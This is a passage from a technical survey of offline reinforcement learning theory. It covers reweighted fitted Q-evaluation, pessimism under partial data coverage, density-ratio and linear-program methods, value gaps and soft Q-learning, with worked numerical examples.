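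At γ = 5/6, each function is the closest fit in the class to its own update, so β = 1. Every weight therefore has a score of zero, just as every weight satisfies LSTD's equation. Small finite classes often have β = 1 too. In both the one-state problem with the candidates (0, 0) and (9, 10) and Foster and colleagues' family, the wrong candidate is the closest fit in the class to its own update. The lower bound therefore has β = 1, which is the only case the new guarantee excludes.

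Zanette notes that when β is close to 1, the older bound can be tighter, at least until there is enough data. The new guarantee also applies to the limit of FQE whenever FQE converges.

### Reweighting the regression

Reducing state 1's share of the data from one half to 5% was enough to make FQE converge in the two-state example. An offline learner cannot choose its data, but it can give some tuples more weight in the regression. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, turned this reweighting into a method with a guarantee for nonlinear classes.

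They attribute FQE's instability to a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. Regression onto a convex class, one that contains every weighted average of its members, never increases the root mean squared distance between two functions under the data distribution. The Bellman operator shrinks distances under certain distributions produced by the evaluated policy, but it may enlarge them under the data distribution. FQE alternates the two steps, so it can diverge.

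The remedy is to run the regression under a distribution d that suits the Bellman operator. If we start in a state drawn from the data, choose actions with the evaluated policy π, and stop before each further step with probability 1 − γ′, the state-action pair at which we stop has distribution d. Here γ′ is a second discount factor, which may equal γ.

A pair drawn from d is either the first pair, with probability 1 − γ′, or the result of taking one step from another draw from d, with probability γ′. So the distribution one step after d gives no pair more than 1/γ′ times its probability under d. For two functions f and g, the mean squared difference after one step is then at most 1/γ′ times the mean squared difference under d. The Bellman operator multiplies differences by γ, which gives

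‖T^π f − T^π g‖_d ≤ (γ/√γ′) · ‖f − g‖_d.

This is a contraction if γ′ is greater than γ². Choosing γ′ = γ gives a contraction factor of √γ, or about 0.975 at γ = 0.95. Regression under d does not increase the distance, so the whole round is a contraction. If the class contains Q^π, the iteration converges to it, even if the class is not complete. If Q^π is outside the class, the limit's error is at most 1/(1 − √γ) times that of the best approximation in the class, or about 39 times at γ = 0.95.

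The method multiplies each tuple's squared error by the density ratio d(s,a)/μ(s,a) and leaves the rest of FQE unchanged. In the two-state example with evenly split data and γ′ = γ = 0.95, d assigns probability 0.025 to state 1 and 0.975 to state 2, so the weights are 0.05 and 1.95. With these weights, each round multiplies w by 0.956 instead of 1.14, and after 100 rounds w is about 1% of its starting value.

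### The weights and the overlap they require

The learner has to estimate the density ratio, and van der Laan and Kallus do this with fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation (FORE). FORE relies on the same description of d as a mixture of first pairs and one-step continuations. Starting from equal weights, it repeatedly fits a new ratio to the mixture implied by the last one. It needs the recorded transitions but no rewards. The guarantee for the combined method assumes that one class contains Q^π and another contains the density ratio, so the learner must be able to represent both functions.

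Errors in the weights matter only when the Bellman update T^πf lies outside the function class. In the analysis, the weight error multiplies the distance from T^πf to its projection onto the class, which is zero under completeness. Under realizability, this distance shrinks to zero as f approaches Q^π. With suitable smoothness conditions, the final bound then depends on the weight error only through a power greater than one, so moderately accurate weights can be enough.

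The data must still cover d, so the density ratio needs an upper bound. The guarantee with FORE also needs the ratio to have a lower bound above zero on every recorded state-action pair. This excludes any policy that never takes some recorded action, which includes most deterministic policies. The theory also requires a convex function class, and standard neural networks do not form one.

Foster and colleagues' family fails the coverage requirement because the process that defines d restarts from every recorded state, including the unplanted ones, and from those it can reach Z, which has no data. Restarting only from the true start state would avoid Z. But the correct weights would then be zero on all unplanted states, so a class containing those weights would need a different function for each possible hidden subset.

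van der Laan and Kallus first tested the method on small problems in which they could calculate the density ratio exactly. In a version of Baird's seven-state example, unweighted FQE became slow or diverged as the data-collecting policy moved away from the evaluated one, while the weighted version kept converging quickly. They also used randomly generated MDPs with 100 states, four actions and five features. The linear class contained Q^π but was not complete. At high discount factors, unweighted FQE diverged and weighted FQE did not. These results confirm the mechanism, but a real learner would not have exact ratios.

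A third experiment used estimated ratios in a noisy version of CartPole, a task in which a cart must balance a pole. There were 50 datasets of 25,000 transitions each, and the discount factor was 0.98. Weighting reduced the average error in the policy's estimated value from 6.000 to 5.148 (14%) and gave the better estimate in 44 of the 50 datasets. Both errors are fairly small, since rewards between 0 and 3 allow returns as high as 150 in this task.

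The two CartPole policies were similar, and the effective sample size after weighting was still about 76% of the original. The experiment calculated each method's fixed point directly instead of running the iteration. It therefore tested whether learned weights make the fixed point more accurate, not whether they prevent the iteration from diverging.

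## Covering only one good policy

The policy-learning guarantees described so far require data that cover every policy the algorithm might choose. Real datasets rarely do. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medical records, in which treatments with a poor prognosis may be rare or absent. A policy that prescribes those treatments makes the all-policy coefficient C enormous, even if the records contain many examples of what a better physician would do. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) gives a similar example of driving data, which are unlikely to include many cars going off a cliff.

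Covering every policy seems unnecessary, because a learner can avoid a bad treatment without knowing exactly how bad it is. Partial coverage requires only that the data cover one good policy, called the comparator. Algorithms that work with partial coverage rely on pessimism, which means they choose the policy with the highest guaranteed value.

### Choosing by the lower bound

Suppose a learner must choose once between two actions with rewards of 0 or 1. The first action averages 0.6 over 1,000 samples, and the second averages 1.0 over two samples. A greedy learner picks the second, even though an action with a true mean of 0.3 would produce two rewards of 1 in 9% of datasets.

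The true mean is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the average of n samples with probability at least 1−δ, by Hoeffding's inequality. For δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.04 for the well-recorded action and 0.96 for the rare one. The lower bounds are therefore about 0.56 and 0.04, so a pessimistic learner picks the well-recorded action.

Jiang and Xie give a short argument for this rule. The learner chooses the action with the highest lower bound, so if the bounds are valid, the chosen action's true value is at least the lower bound of every other action. Compared with any other action, the learner therefore loses at most the difference between that action's true value and its lower bound. For the well-recorded action, this difference is at most 0.09, however uncertain the other action is.

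The guarantee is weak for poorly covered actions. If the rare action's true mean is 1, the pessimistic learner gives up about 0.4. An online learner usually favors uncertain actions because trying them yields information, but an offline learner gains no information from its choice.

In a multi-step problem, the loss comes from underestimates along the comparator's path and overestimates along the learned policy's path. Pessimism removes the overestimates, so the data no longer have to cover the learned policy.

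### Penalties for rare states and actions

A policy's estimated return minus an error bound that contains its coefficient C is a lower bound on its true return. The learner can't compute this lower bound, because C depends on how often the policy visits each state, and the learner doesn't know the dynamics that determine this.

Liu, Agarwal and colleagues estimate how common each state-action pair is in the data. If the estimate is below a threshold, their algorithm treats the pair's value as 0, the lowest possible, both in the regression targets and when choosing actions. The resulting policy performs at least about as well as any policy that rarely visits such pairs. Some earlier methods checked only whether an action was common in its state, so they could rely on value estimates from states that hardly appeared in the data. In one small test problem, earlier methods did worse as the dataset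 grew, because larger datasets included a few misleading rare events. The problem went away with very large datasets.

The method needs a good estimate of the data distribution, which is hard to obtain in a large state space. It also needs completeness for a Bellman operator that includes the cutoff.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) subtracts a penalty from the result of each regression before using it in the next round. The penalty is an upper bound on the regression's error at each state-action pair. Jiang and Xie show that the loss relative to the comparator is then at most twice the discounted sum of the penalties along the comparator's path.

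For a linear class, the penalty is proportional to √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), where φ is the feature vector of the state-action pair and Σ is the feature covariance matrix of the data. If 99% of the data have features (1, 0) and 1% have features (0, 1), the penalty is about ten times as large for (0, 1) as for (1, 0).

Subtracting the penalty usually produces a function outside F, so ordinary completeness is not enough. Theorists often assume instead that F contains Tf for every function f, including those outside F. A linear class satisfies this only in low-rank MDPs with the same features. In 2021, Rashidinejad and colleagues built a framework that covers both expert demonstrations and more varied datasets, using a coefficient that compares the data with a single expert policy.

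### Bellman-consistent pessimism

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, need neither a density estimate nor a penalty for each pair. Their learner has a function class F and a set Π of candidate policies. For each policy π, it takes these steps:

1. Estimate the squared Bellman error of every f in F with the minimax score described earlier, using π's own action in place of the maximum and F for both classes.
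2. Keep every f whose score is below a threshold of order V² · ln(|F||Π|/δ)/n, where V is the largest possible return.
3. Score π by the lowest value that any of the remaining functions gives it in the start state.

The algorithm outputs the policy with the highest score.

In the example with two actions, a candidate function is a pair of values between 0 and 1. Its estimated Bellman error is the squared distance from the sample averages, weighted by each action's share of the data. Suppose the threshold is 0.002. Every remaining function then assigns the well-recorded action at least 0.555, but some assign the rare action 0 because only two of the 1,002 samples concern it. The scores are therefore about 0.555 and 0, and the algorithm picks the well-recorded action.

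If F contains Q^π for every policy π, the threshold is high enough that, with high probability, the learner keeps them all. Each policy's score is then at most its true return. The loss relative to the comparator is therefore at most the comparator's return minus its score, by the same argument as for single actions.

That score comes from some function f that the learner kept for the comparator. For any function f and policy π,

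f(start) − J(π) = (average of f − T^πf under π) / (1−γ),

where f(start) is the value f gives π in the start state, J(π) is the true return, and the average weights each pair by how often π visits it, with later visits discounted. The comparator's score can therefore be far too low only if f has a large Bellman error along the comparator's path.

Completeness for the comparator ensures that every function the learner kept for it has a small true Bellman error on the data. Coverage carries this error over to the comparator's path at a cost of √C. If e is the root mean squared Bellman error on the data, the loss is at most

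√C · e/(1−γ).

The coefficient C here belongs to the comparator alone. To come within ε·V of the comparator's return, the learner needs a number of samples of order

C · ln(|F||Π|/δ) / (ε²(1−γ)²).

With C = 10, a million functions, a million policies, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this is about 3.1 × 10⁶, compared with 1.7 × 10⁸ in the formula for FQI. The improvement comes from the identity above, not from pessimism. The identity adds up errors only once, while the FQI proof adds them up over the rounds and again over the steps of the greedy policy.

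The comparator can be suboptimal. If a policy in Π collected the data, its coefficient is 1, so with enough data the learned policy is at most slightly worse than that policy. Xie, Cheng and colleagues also find that, for a linear class with d features and few actions, their bound requires fewer samples, by a factor of order d, than bounds for methods that penalize each state-action pair.

### Which policies need completeness

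Xie, Cheng and colleagues assumed completeness for every policy in Π. Jiang and Xie showed that the same algorithm needs it only for the comparator:

| Condition | Comparator | Other policies in Π |
|---|---|---|
| The data cover π | Required | Not required |
| F contains Q^π | Required | Required |
| F contains T^πf for every f in F | Required | Not required |

The Bellman update for π leaves Q^π unchanged. If F contains Q^π, the estimated Bellman error of Q^π is therefore close to zero even when F is not complete for π. The learner keeps Q^π, so π's score cannot exceed its true return. Without completeness, the learner may also keep functions with large Bellman errors, which can only lower π's score. A lower score does no harm for most policies, but it would break the guarantee for the comparator, whose score must be close to its true return.

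Unlike coverage, realizability is needed for bad policies too. If the function class F lacked Q^π for some bad policy π, every function in F might overstate that policy's value, and the learner might choose it.

Scoring a large set of policies one by one is impractical, so Xie, Cheng and colleagues propose a second algorithm. It repeatedly finds a pessimistic value function for the current policy, then shifts the policy's probability toward actions to which that function assigns higher values. The algorithm is efficient for linear classes, but it needs completeness for every policy it might produce. Its general error bound shrinks only as n^(−1/5), so halving the bound takes 32 times as much data, compared with four times as much at a rate of n^(−1/2).

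### Pessimism with a class of models

Chen and Jiang had shown that, with good coverage, a class of models needs only realizability. Liu, Snyder and Wei report that Uehara and Sun proved in 2021 that realizability is still enough when the data cover only the comparator policy.

Jiang and Xie describe an algorithm of this kind that keeps every model under which the recorded transitions are nearly as likely as under the best-fitting model. It then scores each policy by its lowest return among these models and picks the policy with the highest score.

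This works without a completeness assumption because each model determines a value function for every policy. Suppose a model's next-state probabilities at some pair differ from the true ones by p in total. The value function it gives any policy has a Bellman error of at most γ·p·V at that pair, which is 0.18 for p = 0.02, γ = 0.9 and V = 10. A model that fits the data well therefore gives every policy a value function with a small Bellman error on the data. The sample bound doesn't include ln|Π| because a model's fit to the transitions does not depend on the policy.

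### When the class is only meant to contain Q*

FQI and similar methods use a function class that is meant to contain Q* but need not contain the value function of every policy. Completeness then refers to T instead of T^π. Chen and Jiang showed that these two conditions are enough with all-policy coverage. In 2026, Liu, Snyder and Wei proved that they are not enough with partial coverage. Song and colleagues had made a similar claim in 2022, but their example only shows that a particular algorithm fails.

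The hard problems last three steps, without discounting:

- In the start state, the actions u and v each give a reward of 0 or 1. The chance of a 1 is 1/2 for one action and 1/2 + Δ for the other. The better-paying action leads to a random state in group B, and the other leads to a random state in group A. Both groups are equally large.
- Each state in the two groups has a single action with no reward. It leads from group A to the end state A′ and from group B to the end state B′.
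- Both end states offer the actions x, y and z. The safe action z pays 0 in A′ and 1 in B′. One of x and y is a trap that pays −2 in both end states. The other pays 1 in A′ and 0 in B′.

The learner doesn't know which of u and v gives the higher reward, which of x and y is the trap, or which states belong to which group.

The highest reward is 1 in both end states, so every state in the two groups has an optimal value of 1. In the start state, Q* is 1.5 + Δ for the action with the higher reward and 1.5 for the other. Q* has two possible forms in the start state and two in the end states, so a class of four functions contains Q* for every problem in the family.

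This class is also complete, because the Bellman update of each of its four functions is Q*. All four have a best value of 1 in each group state and each end state, so the update gives every group state the value 1, adds 1 to the true expected rewards in the start state, and reproduces the true rewards in the end states.

The data come from a policy that chooses u and v equally often and always ends with z. The optimal policy takes the higher-reward action, passes through group B and ends with z. At every step, the state-action pairs it visits make up half of that step's data, so its concentrability coefficient is 2.

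### Two ways to find the right action

The data never include x or y. If each is equally likely to be the trap, taking either one gives an average reward of −0.5 in A′ and −1 in B′, so the learner should end with z. The route through group B then returns 1.5 + Δ on average, and the route through group A returns 0.5. A learner that guesses between u and v at the start therefore loses at least half a point on average.

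The learner could compare the rewards of u and v to find the action with the higher reward, but this takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples. It could also try to follow the transitions from an action to an end state. One tuple shows that u leads to a group state, and another tuple that starts in that state shows which end state follows. This requires the same group state to appear in both kinds of tuple.

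As in Foster and colleagues' first family, it takes on the order of √S samples for such matches to become likely, where S is the number of states. With a million group states, 1,000 tuples from each step give about a 63% chance of a match. By contrast, comparing rewards at Δ = 0.001 takes on the order of a million samples.

Liu, Snyder and Wei prove that no algorithm can do much better than the easier of these two methods. For an expected loss of at most ε, the number of samples must be at least of order

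(1/ε) · min(√S, 1/Δ²).

The factor 1/ε arises as it did in Foster and colleagues' bound, from a version in which the process rarely enters the hard problem.

Δ is the value gap, the smallest difference in Q* between the best and second-best action in any state. In simpler problems, a learner that confuses two actions with a gap of Δ loses only Δ. Here it loses 1 + Δ, because it cannot safely collect the reward that makes the route through group A nearly as good. If the data also covered x and y, the learner could identify the trap and collect the reward of 1 in A′, so it would lose only Δ by choosing wrongly at the start.

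Complete trajectories would show which end state follows u. Liu, Snyder and Wei remove this information by adding layers that redraw the state, as Jia and colleagues did. The optimal policy's coefficient is at most 4, but the number of trajectories needed is still at least of order min(2^H, √S, 1/Δ²)/ε, divided by a polynomial in the horizon H.

### Why a well-located Q* is not enough

The four candidates differ by at most Δ on the recorded pairs, so any of them gives Q* there almost exactly. However, Q* is the value of taking an action and then making the best possible decisions. The route through group A is worth 1.5 only if the learner can tell x from y, which it cannot do from the data.

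To choose safely, the learner needs the values of cautious policies, such as taking u and then z. Under such a policy, states in group A are worth 0 and states in group B are worth 1. All four candidates give every state in both groups the value 1, so the class lacks the value functions of cautious policies, which Bellman-consistent pessimism requires it to contain. Adding them would take one function for each possible division of the states into groups. Uehara and Sun's result doesn't help either, because a realizable class of models would also need a member for each division.

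A common form of pessimism for Q* is to pick the candidate with the lowest optimal value in the start state and follow its greedy policy. All four candidates have an optimal value of 1.5 + Δ there, so they tie under this rule.

The rule can also choose a risky action when the candidates differ. Liu, Snyder and Wei describe a one-state problem with two actions, in which one candidate gives the actions values of 1 and 0, and the other gives 0.49 and 0.51. The rule selects the candidate with the lower maximum, 0.51, and takes the second action. If the other candidate is correct, this loses 1. The first action has the higher worst-case value, 0.49 compared with 0, and choosing it would lose at most 0.02. In longer problems, a set of candidates for Q* generally doesn't determine the worst-case value of an arbitrary policy, so the paper's positive results need further conditions, such as a value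 gap.

### Linear classes

Golowich and Moitra proved that the same three conditions are enough for a linear class. If the class of all linear functions of d known features is complete, their algorithm finds a policy nearly as good as any policy that the data cover. Its running time is polynomial in d, the horizon and the number of samples.

The proof uses a special property of linear classes: if such a class is complete for T, it is also complete for the operator T^π of every policy that is greedy with respect to some linear function. If a policy is greedy for the weights θ, a small enough change to θ + tw leaves the greedy action in each state the same, unless two actions are tied. The Bellman update therefore changes by γt times the expected value of the policy's next action under the weights w. Both updates are linear in the features, so their difference is too. The expected next value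 of any linear function under the policy is therefore linear, as completeness for T^π requires.

Linear policies therefore have linear value functions, so the learner can evaluate cautious policies as well as optimal ones. This result does not apply to the hard example because its four functions do not form a linear class, and including all their weighted sums would break completeness. For instance, if two candidates differ only in which of x and y is the trap, their difference has a best value of 3 in A′ and 2 in B′, so its Bellman update differs between the two groups. A complete linear class would need features that distinguish the groups.

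Small violations of completeness are more costly here than with full coverage. Golowich and Moitra bound the loss by the comparator's coverage coefficient times a polynomial in d and H times

√e + 1/√n,

where e is the inherent Bellman error. Reducing e a hundredfold therefore reduces its contribution only tenfold. They prove that no algorithm can improve on the square root in general, even with two features, two steps and four actions. With full coverage or online learning, the loss grows only in proportion to e.

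A tiny change in the features can change the greedy action. Suppose two final actions have features (1, 1 + h) and (−1, 1 − h) for a tiny h. The data determine that the second feature has weight 1 but don't determine the weight of the first. Choosing at random gives average features of (0, 1), so its expected reward is 1 whatever the unknown weight is. A learner that maximizes the known part takes the first action to gain h over random choice. If the unknown weight is −1, that action earns only h.

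The algorithm makes its policies less sensitive to such changes by adding random noise to the weights before choosing the greedy action. More noise makes the policies more stable but can make them choose worse actions, and the best compromise is a standard deviation of about √e. The comparator in the lower bound is not the optimal policy, and it is still an open question whether the loss can shrink in proportion to e when the data cover an optimal policy.

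## Replacing completeness with density ratios, value gaps or regularization

The minimax algorithm needs completeness to remove the variance term from squaring. In 2019, Chen and Jiang suggested that a second class containing a different kind of object might work instead. The most studied choice is a class W of weight functions that contains a density ratio w(s,a) = d(s,a)/μ(s,a), where d(s,a) is the share of discounted time a policy spends at (s,a).

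### Averaging instead of squaring

For any candidate f and any weight function w,

E_μ[w(s,a) · (f(s,a) − r − γ · max over a' of f(s',a'))] = E_μ[w(s,a) · (f − Tf)(s,a)].

This holds because w depends only on s and a, and the average of r + γ · max f(s',a') for a given pair is Tf(s,a). The learner therefore needs only one next state per sample and can avoid double sampling. In the earlier example of an action worth 4.5 with sampled targets of 0 and 9, the gaps between value and target are 4.5 and −4.5, which average to zero.

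If w is the density ratio of a policy, the w-weighted average of the Bellman error over the data equals the average Bellman error over the states and actions that policy visits. When the task is to evaluate the policy, dividing this average by 1−γ gives the error in f's estimate of the return, by the same identity as in Bellman-consistent pessimism.

Take Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example with γ = 0.95, evenly split data and a process that starts in state 1. The density ratios are 0.1 and 1.9. A candidate that gives the states the values θ and 2θ has Bellman errors of −0.9θ and 0.1θ, so their weighted average is

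0.5 · 0.1 · (−0.9θ) + 0.5 · 1.9 · 0.1θ = 0.05θ.

Only the correct value, θ = 0, makes this zero, even though FQE diverges on the same data.

Uehara, Huang and Jiang (2019), in *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation*, turned the idea into two methods for estimating a policy's return. Minimax Q-function learning picks the f in F whose largest weighted average Bellman error, over all w in W, is smallest. Minimax weight learning swaps the roles, so it learns w and uses the functions in F as tests. Its test relies on the fact that every visit to a state is either a start or the continuation of an earlier visit. The correct ratio therefore satisfies

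E_μ[w(s,a) · f(s,a)] = (1−γ) · (average of f at the start) + γ · E_μ[w(s,a) · f(s',a')]

for every function f, with a' chosen by the policy. The learner then estimates the return as the weighted average reward divided by 1−γ.

Both methods work if F contains Q^π and W contains the density ratio. Adding test functions cannot break these conditions, because the correct answer passes every test. When F and W are linear in the same features, the methods reproduce LSTD, which also works without completeness. W does not always have to contain the ratio. Uehara, Huang and Jiang show that if F contains only Q^π, a suitable constant weight passes the test and gives the correct return.

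Learning a policy is harder because the required density ratio depends on a policy that isn't known in advance. *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) applies the weighted test to candidates for Q*, and its method requires W to contain the ratio of every policy it might output. A method that Jiang and Huang analyzed in the same year needs only the optimal policy's ratio in W, but F must contain the value function of every candidate policy.

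### A linear program over visits

Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, avoided such requirements on every policy. They start from a classical way to solve an MDP without evaluating any policy, in which the unknowns are the visit shares d(s,a). The problem is to maximize the average reward Σ d(s,a) · r(s,a) subject to d ≥ 0 and, for every state s,

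Σ d(s,a) over a = (1−γ) · (starting probability of s) + γ · Σ P(s|s',a') · d(s',a') over all pairs (s',a').

Every d that satisfies these constraints belongs to some policy, which chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to d(s,a). The objective and constraints are linear in d, so this is a linear program.

An offline learner cannot write down the constraints because it doesn't know P. The standard remedy is to give each constraint a Lagrange multiplier v(s), a price for violating it. Replacing d with w · μ then turns the sums into averages over the data:

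L(v,w) = (1−γ) · (average of v at the start) + E_μ[w(s,a) · (r + γv(s') − v(s))] − (α/2) · E_μ[w(s,a)²].

The learner maximizes over w in W and minimizes over v in a class V. The last term, a regularizer of strength α, favors policies close to the data. Zhan and colleagues allow other strongly convex penalties, but the square is the simplest. Without a regularizer, the solution is the optimal state-value function and the density ratio of an optimal policy.

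Those two functions are not enough to find a good policy. Suppose going left from the start state A leads to B, which gives a reward of 1. Going right leads to C, where one of two actions gives a reward of 1, but which one is unknown. The data contain both actions in A, but never C. The optimal value function v equals 1 in all three states. Let V contain only v, and let W contain the correct ratio for going left and then visiting B, together with a false one for going right and then visiting B. No policy can go right and then visit B, but L is the same for both ratios because v gives B and C the same value. A learner that picks the false ratio goes right and has to guess which action to take in C.

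With a regularizer, the correct multiplier no longer assigns B and C the same value. Suppose there is no discounting, half the data come from B, and a quarter come from each action in A. At α = 0.01, the solution assigns 0.98 to B, 0.94 to A and at most 0.94 to C. Going right then looks worse than going left, and the false ratio scores at least 0.04 lower.

The guarantee needs three conditions:

- W contains w*_α, the density ratio of the policy that solves the regularized problem.
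- V contains v*_α, the multiplier at that solution.
- The data cover the regularized optimal policy, so w*_α is bounded.

Neither class has to be closed under any operation, because the solution is a saddle point, where changing v or w alone cannot improve that variable's side of the objective. Restricting the search to V and W only removes alternatives, so it cannot create an improvement.

Estimating L from n samples gives an error of order 1/√n. The regularizer curves the objective, so a w whose score is within e of the maximum lies within a distance of order √(e/α) of w*_α. For fixed α, the loss relative to the regularized optimum therefore shrinks as n^(−1/4), and reaching a loss of ε takes on the order of ε^(−4) samples. To compete with the true optimum, the learner must also make α proportional to ε, which raises the requirement to the order of ε^(−6) samples, so halving the loss takes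 64 times as much data.

An upper limit on w lets the same algorithm compete with the best policy that the data cover, even if the data cover no optimal policy. The realizability conditions then apply to the solution under this limit. Zhan and colleagues also prove a rate of ε^(−2) without a regularizer, but only if the data cover every policy and the optimal policy's state density ratio is bounded away from zero in every state.

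### Using a value gap

Chen and Jiang (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability*, point out that the regularized multiplier v*_α doesn't obey any form of Bellman equation. Their method uses the ordinary Q* and density ratio of the optimal policy, and it requires a value gap of at least g instead of regularization.

The learner keeps every f in F whose weighted average Bellman error is close to zero for all w in W. From these it picks the function with the lowest start-state value and follows its greedy policy. Q* is among the functions kept, so the chosen function's start value cannot exceed the optimal return. Since W contains the optimal policy's density ratio, the chosen function's Bellman errors also average nearly zero along the optimal policy's path, so its start value cannot be far below the optimal return.

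This argument doesn't use the value gap, so the learner can estimate the optimal return without one, but it may still fail to find a policy that achieves that return. A wrong candidate may give an unrecorded branch the same value as the optimal branch. Its errors lie off the optimal path, where the weights are zero, and its greedy policy may break the tie by taking the bad branch.

Suppose instead that in every state, the chosen function assigns its best action a value at least g higher than any other action's. Each time its greedy policy disagrees with the optimal policy on the optimal path, the function values the greedy action at least g above the optimal one. These excesses would push the function's start value above the optimal return unless Bellman errors offset them. If the errors add up to at most 0.01 and g = 0.1, the expected number of disagreements per episode is at most 0.1. The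 learned policy therefore takes the optimal actions on most of the optimal path.

The number of samples for a problem with H steps is of order

C²H⁷ · ln(|F||W|H/δ) / (ε²g²).

With H = 10, C = 10, a million functions in each class, δ = 0.05, ε = 1 and g = 0.1, the explicit bound is about 2.7 × 10¹³ samples. Estimating the optimal return to the same accuracy takes about 2.7 × 10⁹ samples.

The learner needs a lower bound on the gap because it first discards every candidate function whose gap is smaller than that bound. If it doesn't know one, it can start with a guess, repeatedly halve it and try each resulting policy online, stopping when the observed return is close to the estimated optimum. States without a gap do little harm if no function in W gives them much weight and F contains a function that has a gap and is accurate in the other states.

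### Soft Q-learning

Uehara, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Minimax Soft-Q-learning Under Realizability and Partial Coverage*, combined Q-functions with regularization. Their objective subtracts α · log(π(a|s)/π_b(a|s)) from each reward, where π_b is the policy that collected the data. The maximum in the Bellman equation then becomes a smooth version,

α · log Σ π_b(a|s) · exp(q(s,a)/α), summed over the actions a,

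and the optimal policy gives each action a probability proportional to π_b(a|s) · exp(q(s,a)/α). Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and the data contain the better one 10% of the time. At α = 1, the policy chooses the better action with probability 0.23. At α = 0.1, the probability is above 0.999.

The algorithm minimizes the average of q²/2 subject to the soft Bellman equation. The squared term adds curvature, as the regularizer on w does for Zhan and colleagues, so a function that nearly solves the problem must be close to the correct one. The term doesn't change the answer, because the equation alone determines the soft Q-function. F must contain the soft Q-function q*_α, and a second class must contain the Lagrange multiplier l*_α for the Bellman constraint. This multiplier resembles a density ratio that compares the data with the soft-optimal policy's visits when the policy starts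 from recorded states and actions, with each start weighted by its value.

Because the method starts from recorded pairs, it can be used even when the ordinary density ratio is infinite. For example, if a treatment policy is meant for patients unlike the volunteers in a clinical trial, some of those patients' states may never occur in the data. Zhan and colleagues' guarantee excludes this case, but Uehara, Kallus and colleagues' guarantee can allow it, for instance when the functions are linear and the data cover the relevant feature directions.

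Their policy needs on the order of ε^(−4) samples to come within ε of the soft-optimal policy's ordinary return. Coming within ε of the true optimum takes on the order of ε^(−8) samples, more than the ε^(−6) of Zhan and colleagues. A second version sets α to zero and replaces the strict gap with a soft margin. Along the optimal path, the probability that an action falls short of the best one by a non-zero amount less than t must be at most (t/t₀)^β for some constants t₀ and β. The number of samples then grows as (1/ε)^(2 + 4/β). The exponent is 6 when β = 1, for example when the shortfalls are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it falls to 2 with a strict gap.

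Rashidinejad and colleagues developed a related approach using an augmented Lagrangian, and Ozdaglar and colleagues revisited the linear program for general function classes. Later papers describe the assumptions behind these two results differently. Uehara, Kallus and colleagues write that both rely on a form of completeness or on realizability for every policy, while Liu, Snyder and Wei group them with results that need density-ratio realizability and a regularizer.

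### Estimation error and decision complexity

The 2026 lower bound for partial coverage showed that estimating Q* well and choosing a safe policy are separate difficulties. Liu, Snyder and Wei used this observation to derive a general bound with one term for each difficulty.

The learner first uses the data to form a confidence set of candidate Q-functions that contains Q*. It then plays a game in which it chooses a policy, possibly at random, and an adversary chooses an environment M whose optimal Q-function is in the set. The adversary's payoff is the learner's loss in M minus λ · D(M), where D(M) is the largest squared average Bellman error that any candidate has in M along M's optimal path.

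The penalty makes some environments less threatening. If the data cover the real optimal policy, candidates with large errors along its path have already left the set, so D is small for the real environment. The learner can therefore worry less about environments in which D is large. Since the real environment is one of the adversary's options,

loss ≤ (value of the game) + λ · D(real environment).

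The first term is the decision complexity and the second is the estimation error.

The method restores a kind of caution that earlier methods for Q* lacked. In the earlier example, two actions are worth either 1 and 0 or 0.49 and 0.51. Value-centric pessimism, Chen and Jiang's 2022 rule of following the candidate with the lowest start value, may lose 1. Policy-centric pessimism, which compares the worst case of each action, loses at most 0.02. In the game, D is about 0.26 in both environments. The learner does best by choosing the first action with probability 0.98, which limits its expected loss to about 0.02 in either environment.

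The difference is clearer with a third action, where the candidates value the three actions at (1, 0, 0.99) and (0, 1, 0.99). Both candidates have a maximum of 1, so value-centric pessimism selects one of the first two actions and may lose 1. The third action is never optimal, but it loses only 0.01 under either candidate.

Liu, Snyder and Wei give three ways to control each part of the loss:

| Part | Condition | What it requires |
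|---|---|---|
| Decision complexity | Value gap | The best action in each state wins by a fixed margin |
| Decision complexity | Curved decision boundary | Value falls fast enough as an action's features move away from the best ones |
| Decision complexity | Regularization | The objective penalizes distance from a reference policy |
| Estimation error | Completeness | A class G contains Tf for every f in F |
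| Estimation error | Density-ratio realizability | W contains the optimal policy's ratio |
| Estimation error | Low Bellman rank | Average Bellman errors have few dimensions, and the data contain pairs of samples from the same policy |

Any condition for the first part works with any condition for the second, given suitable coverage of the optimal policy. Earlier work had addressed only two of the nine combinations: density ratios with a value gap, and density ratios with regularization.

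With a gap g, the decision complexity is at most H²/(2λg²) plus another copy of the estimation error. Under completeness or density-ratio realizability, D for the real environment shrinks as 1/n. Setting λ = √n makes the whole loss shrink as 1/√n, and the learner doesn't need to know g or test anything online. So completeness, realizability of Q* and partial coverage are enough if the gap is large. This is consistent with the lower bound, where the required number of samples grows as the gap shrinks.

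The curvature condition is for continuous actions, where neighboring actions have almost the same value, so no value gap can exist. For example, if actions are directions on the unit circle and an action's value is the cosine of its angle from the best direction, the loss from choosing an action is half its squared distance from the best one. A small error in estimating Q* then moves the chosen action only a little. The theorem also assumes that Q* is linear in the features and that no policy's value changes abruptly between similar actions.

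### From ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻² in soft Q-learning

Regularization controls the decision complexity because the regularized return is flat near its maximum. For example, with two actions worth 1 and 0, a reference policy that chooses them equally often, and α = 1, the policy that maximizes the regularized return chooses the better action with probability 0.731. Compared with that policy, one that chooses it with probability 0.631 loses 0.1 in ordinary reward but only 0.024 in regularized return. If the probability is only 0.01 too low, the losses are 0.01 and 0.00025, so reducing the policy error tenfold reduces the regularized loss about a hundredfold.

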